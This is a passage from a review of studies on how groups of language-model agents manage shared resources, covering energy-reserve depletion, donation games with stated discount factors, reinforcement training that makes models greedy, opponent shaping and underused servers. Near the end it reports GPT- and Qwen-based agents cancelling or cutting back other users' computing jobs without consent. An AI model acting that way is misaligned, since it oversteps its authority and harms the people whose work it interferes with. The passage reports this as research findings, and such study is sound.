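| Can easily feed everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks until it can only just feed everyone on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks until it can't feed everyone | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the first row is uncertain because it isn't statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores because the rules differ.

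In the second row, agents had to save during the good rounds for the bad ones. This lake left almost no room for mistakes, so their failure isn't necessarily a sign of short-sightedness. In the third, the group had to draw on savings or lose a member. Agents often drafted laws to expel someone and then voted those laws down. The votes weren't the whole problem, because when one agent could pass laws alone, every expulsion law passed but only 15 percent of runs succeeded. Giving the group shared savings at the start raised the figure to 27.5 percent, as did letting the models reason for longer.

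### Draining an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons*, a July 2026 study, tests whether agents will protect a resource they need later. Four copies of one model each manage the supply of one electricity user. Each user has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so the group is 11 kWh short. A shared reserve can cover the gap. Agents can also switch off up to 3 kWh of their own demand each night or buy expensive power from the grid.

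The reserve holds 60 kWh and refills fastest when it is half full. The researchers varied how fast it refills. If it refills by at most 9.17 kWh per round, the agents initially have to save 1.83 kWh between them, or about 0.46 kWh each, to stop it from shrinking.

The prompt tells agents to each keep their own supply going for as long as the run lasts and warns that draining the reserve lowers its future capacity. It doesn't tell them to cooperate. Agents can't communicate or see what the others took, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

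The table shows the reserve gap, how far the reserve was below half full on average, as a fraction of the half-full level. The last two rows show calculated results for selfish players with a known discount factor.

| | Need 11, refill up to 11 | Need 11, refill up to 10 | Need 11, refill up to 9.17 | Need 16.2, refill up to 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
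| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Selfish players, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| Selfish players, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as its refill could cover what they needed. Under scarcity they overdrew it, protecting their early supply at the expense of their own later supply. With a refill of at most 9.17 kWh, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, and more than 93 percent of the grid power they had to buy came in the second half of the run.

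Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because selfish players with γ = 0.95 would preserve the reserve. The models' results in the first two scarcity conditions look more like those of players with γ between 0.90 and 0.92. The researchers therefore compare the groups to "impatient optimisers".

The comparison describes only the outcome, and poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. In the condition shown in the last column of the table, all three models overdrew the reserve more than three times as much as selfish players with γ = 0.90. GPT-5.4-mini looks more patient than those players in the other two conditions but much less patient in this one, so no single discount factor fits its behaviour.

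More reasoning helped only Gemini. At the slowest refill rate, high reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't significantly change the gaps for GPT and Grok.

### Telling agents how much the future counts

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (February 2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues come closest to varying the horizon itself. They told groups of nine agents that the discount factor was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. In each round, one agent could give up 1 unit of reward to give another agent 5. The same two agents never met again, so the recipient couldn't return the favour, but it posted a public message about what the donor did.

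Agents take turns in the roles of giver and receiver. As in the earlier game with reputations, giving can be worthwhile only if γ is above the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2 here. The table shows how often agents gave.

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99, no public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
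| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| *Chat models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 0% |

DeepSeek's thinking mode and o4-mini followed the theory closely, almost never giving below the threshold and usually giving above it. Qwen3 also gave more often above the threshold than below it. The researchers class Kimi-K2 as a reasoning model too, but it gave about half the time even below the threshold. The chat models were less consistent. GPT-4o Mini gave nearly every time at every discount factor, and Llama 4 Maverick gave less at 0.5 than at 0.1. These are averages over five runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

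The last column shows that a high discount factor wasn't enough to make the reasoning models give. Without public messages, a donor gains nothing by giving, and none of these models gave. They also gave in at most 2 percent of rounds when messages were public but the agents knew which round was the last. GPT-4o Mini still gave 96 percent of the time. Reasoning models therefore seem to respond more to incentives, which makes them less generous in some games and more reliable in others.

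The study's prompts normally included information about the game's equilibria, which may have helped the models reach the textbook answer. Removing this information made little difference to the strongest reasoning models at γ = 0.99, the only value tested.

Putting a discount factor in a prompt also differs from training with one. A language model gets "0.1" as text and can reason about what it implies, while a Q-learner doesn't receive the number as input.

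### Training language models on their own rewards

A few studies do train language models by reinforcement learning in the game, so they are much closer to the experiments with apples and coins. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* started with models that tended to cooperate and trained them on their own rewards in three two-player games. The models became greedy in all three games.

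In one of the games, two players divide hats, books and balls. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 each to the other. If both players ask for all ten, each gets five, for a total of 55 points. If the second player asks for none, the total is 100. That player gives up 5 points now and gains only if its partner does the same when the values are reversed. Models trained on their own rewards learned to keep asking for items that were worth little to them.

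These greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that hadn't been trained on the games and cooperated too readily. Advantage alignment, the learning-aware method described earlier, produced agents that cooperated with one another and punished greedy ones. Once trained, an agent no longer needs information about its partner's rewards.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model. They first paired two ordinary learners, then replaced one with a "shaper", which learns across several of its partner's updates, like the Shaper agents described earlier. The table gives average rewards per round.

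| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with the shaper's payoffs altered | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first three rows, every agent trained on the game's own payoffs. Two ordinary learners always ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as small neural networks usually do. Adding a shaper made the result less fair, because the partner kept cooperating while the shaper defected. The partner therefore earned less than the 1 point it could have secured by defecting. Shaping led to mutual cooperation only in the Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by defecting if the other cooperates.

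In the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it valued that outcome most, and the shaper then taught its selfish partner to cooperate. This shows that an agent with suitable preferences can lead a selfish one to cooperate, but not that selfish agents will cooperate with each other. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect.

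Both studies suggest that training incentives can override a language model's cooperative habits. Neither study includes a resource that agents can exhaust, so neither tests whether delayed damage makes the problem worse.

### Losses that greed doesn't explain

Groups of language models can also waste a shared resource by doing too little. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave 4 to 16 researchers one agent each. The agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, and they could message one another. For comparison, a single coordinator handled everyone's requests.

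With Claude Opus 5, the teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible result and the coordinator 64 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the teams achieved 12 percent and the coordinator 32 percent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also scored lower, and their lower scores were associated with lower participation, late starts and especially spending on jobs that never finished.

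An agent that never acts takes nothing from the budget, so it can't be overconsuming. Unfinished jobs do use the budget, and some may have failed because too many agents started work at once, much as in a commons. But an agent gets no benefit from starting a job that goes unfinished, even in the short run.

The remedies point the same way. Adding an agent with no jobs of its own to lead the team improved results at every team size. Told to rank jobs by value, the lead helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In a related test, four agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one, once they knew which fixes mattered most. These changes supplied priorities and a division of responsibility, and left each user's goals alone. (The agents worked for different people, so the methods for dividing credit within a language-model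 team don't directly apply.)

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models behaved aggressively, cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent several times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, probably because an agent was setting priorities.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026) reports that groups left part of a resource idle. Each agent had one job to finish and chose between two servers. In the key test, nine jobs were left with one round to go. Server A could finish six jobs and server B two. Server A had recently been out of order, so the researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request there.

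With four of the five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly every agent then chose A. Six jobs finished and B went unused. An agent that joined eight others at A had a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job, but would certainly have finished it at B, so even a selfish and myopic agent should have chosen B if it expected the others to choose A. The agents didn't know how many jobs were left, but Claude Haiku 5.5 agents still all chose A when the researchers told them.

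The problem arose because identical agents had received identical information. Without coordinating, the best they could do was for each to choose A about 74 percent of the time, which would finish 7.4 jobs on average. The identical learners described earlier had a similar problem and could never start taking turns.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When every agent in a group saw a different number, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 when all nine saw the same one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the averages were 7.25 and 5.50. The different numbers hardly changed the overall share of requests sent to each server, but they made a whole group less likely to choose the same one. They had no effect on Haiku, whose agents kept sending every request to A.
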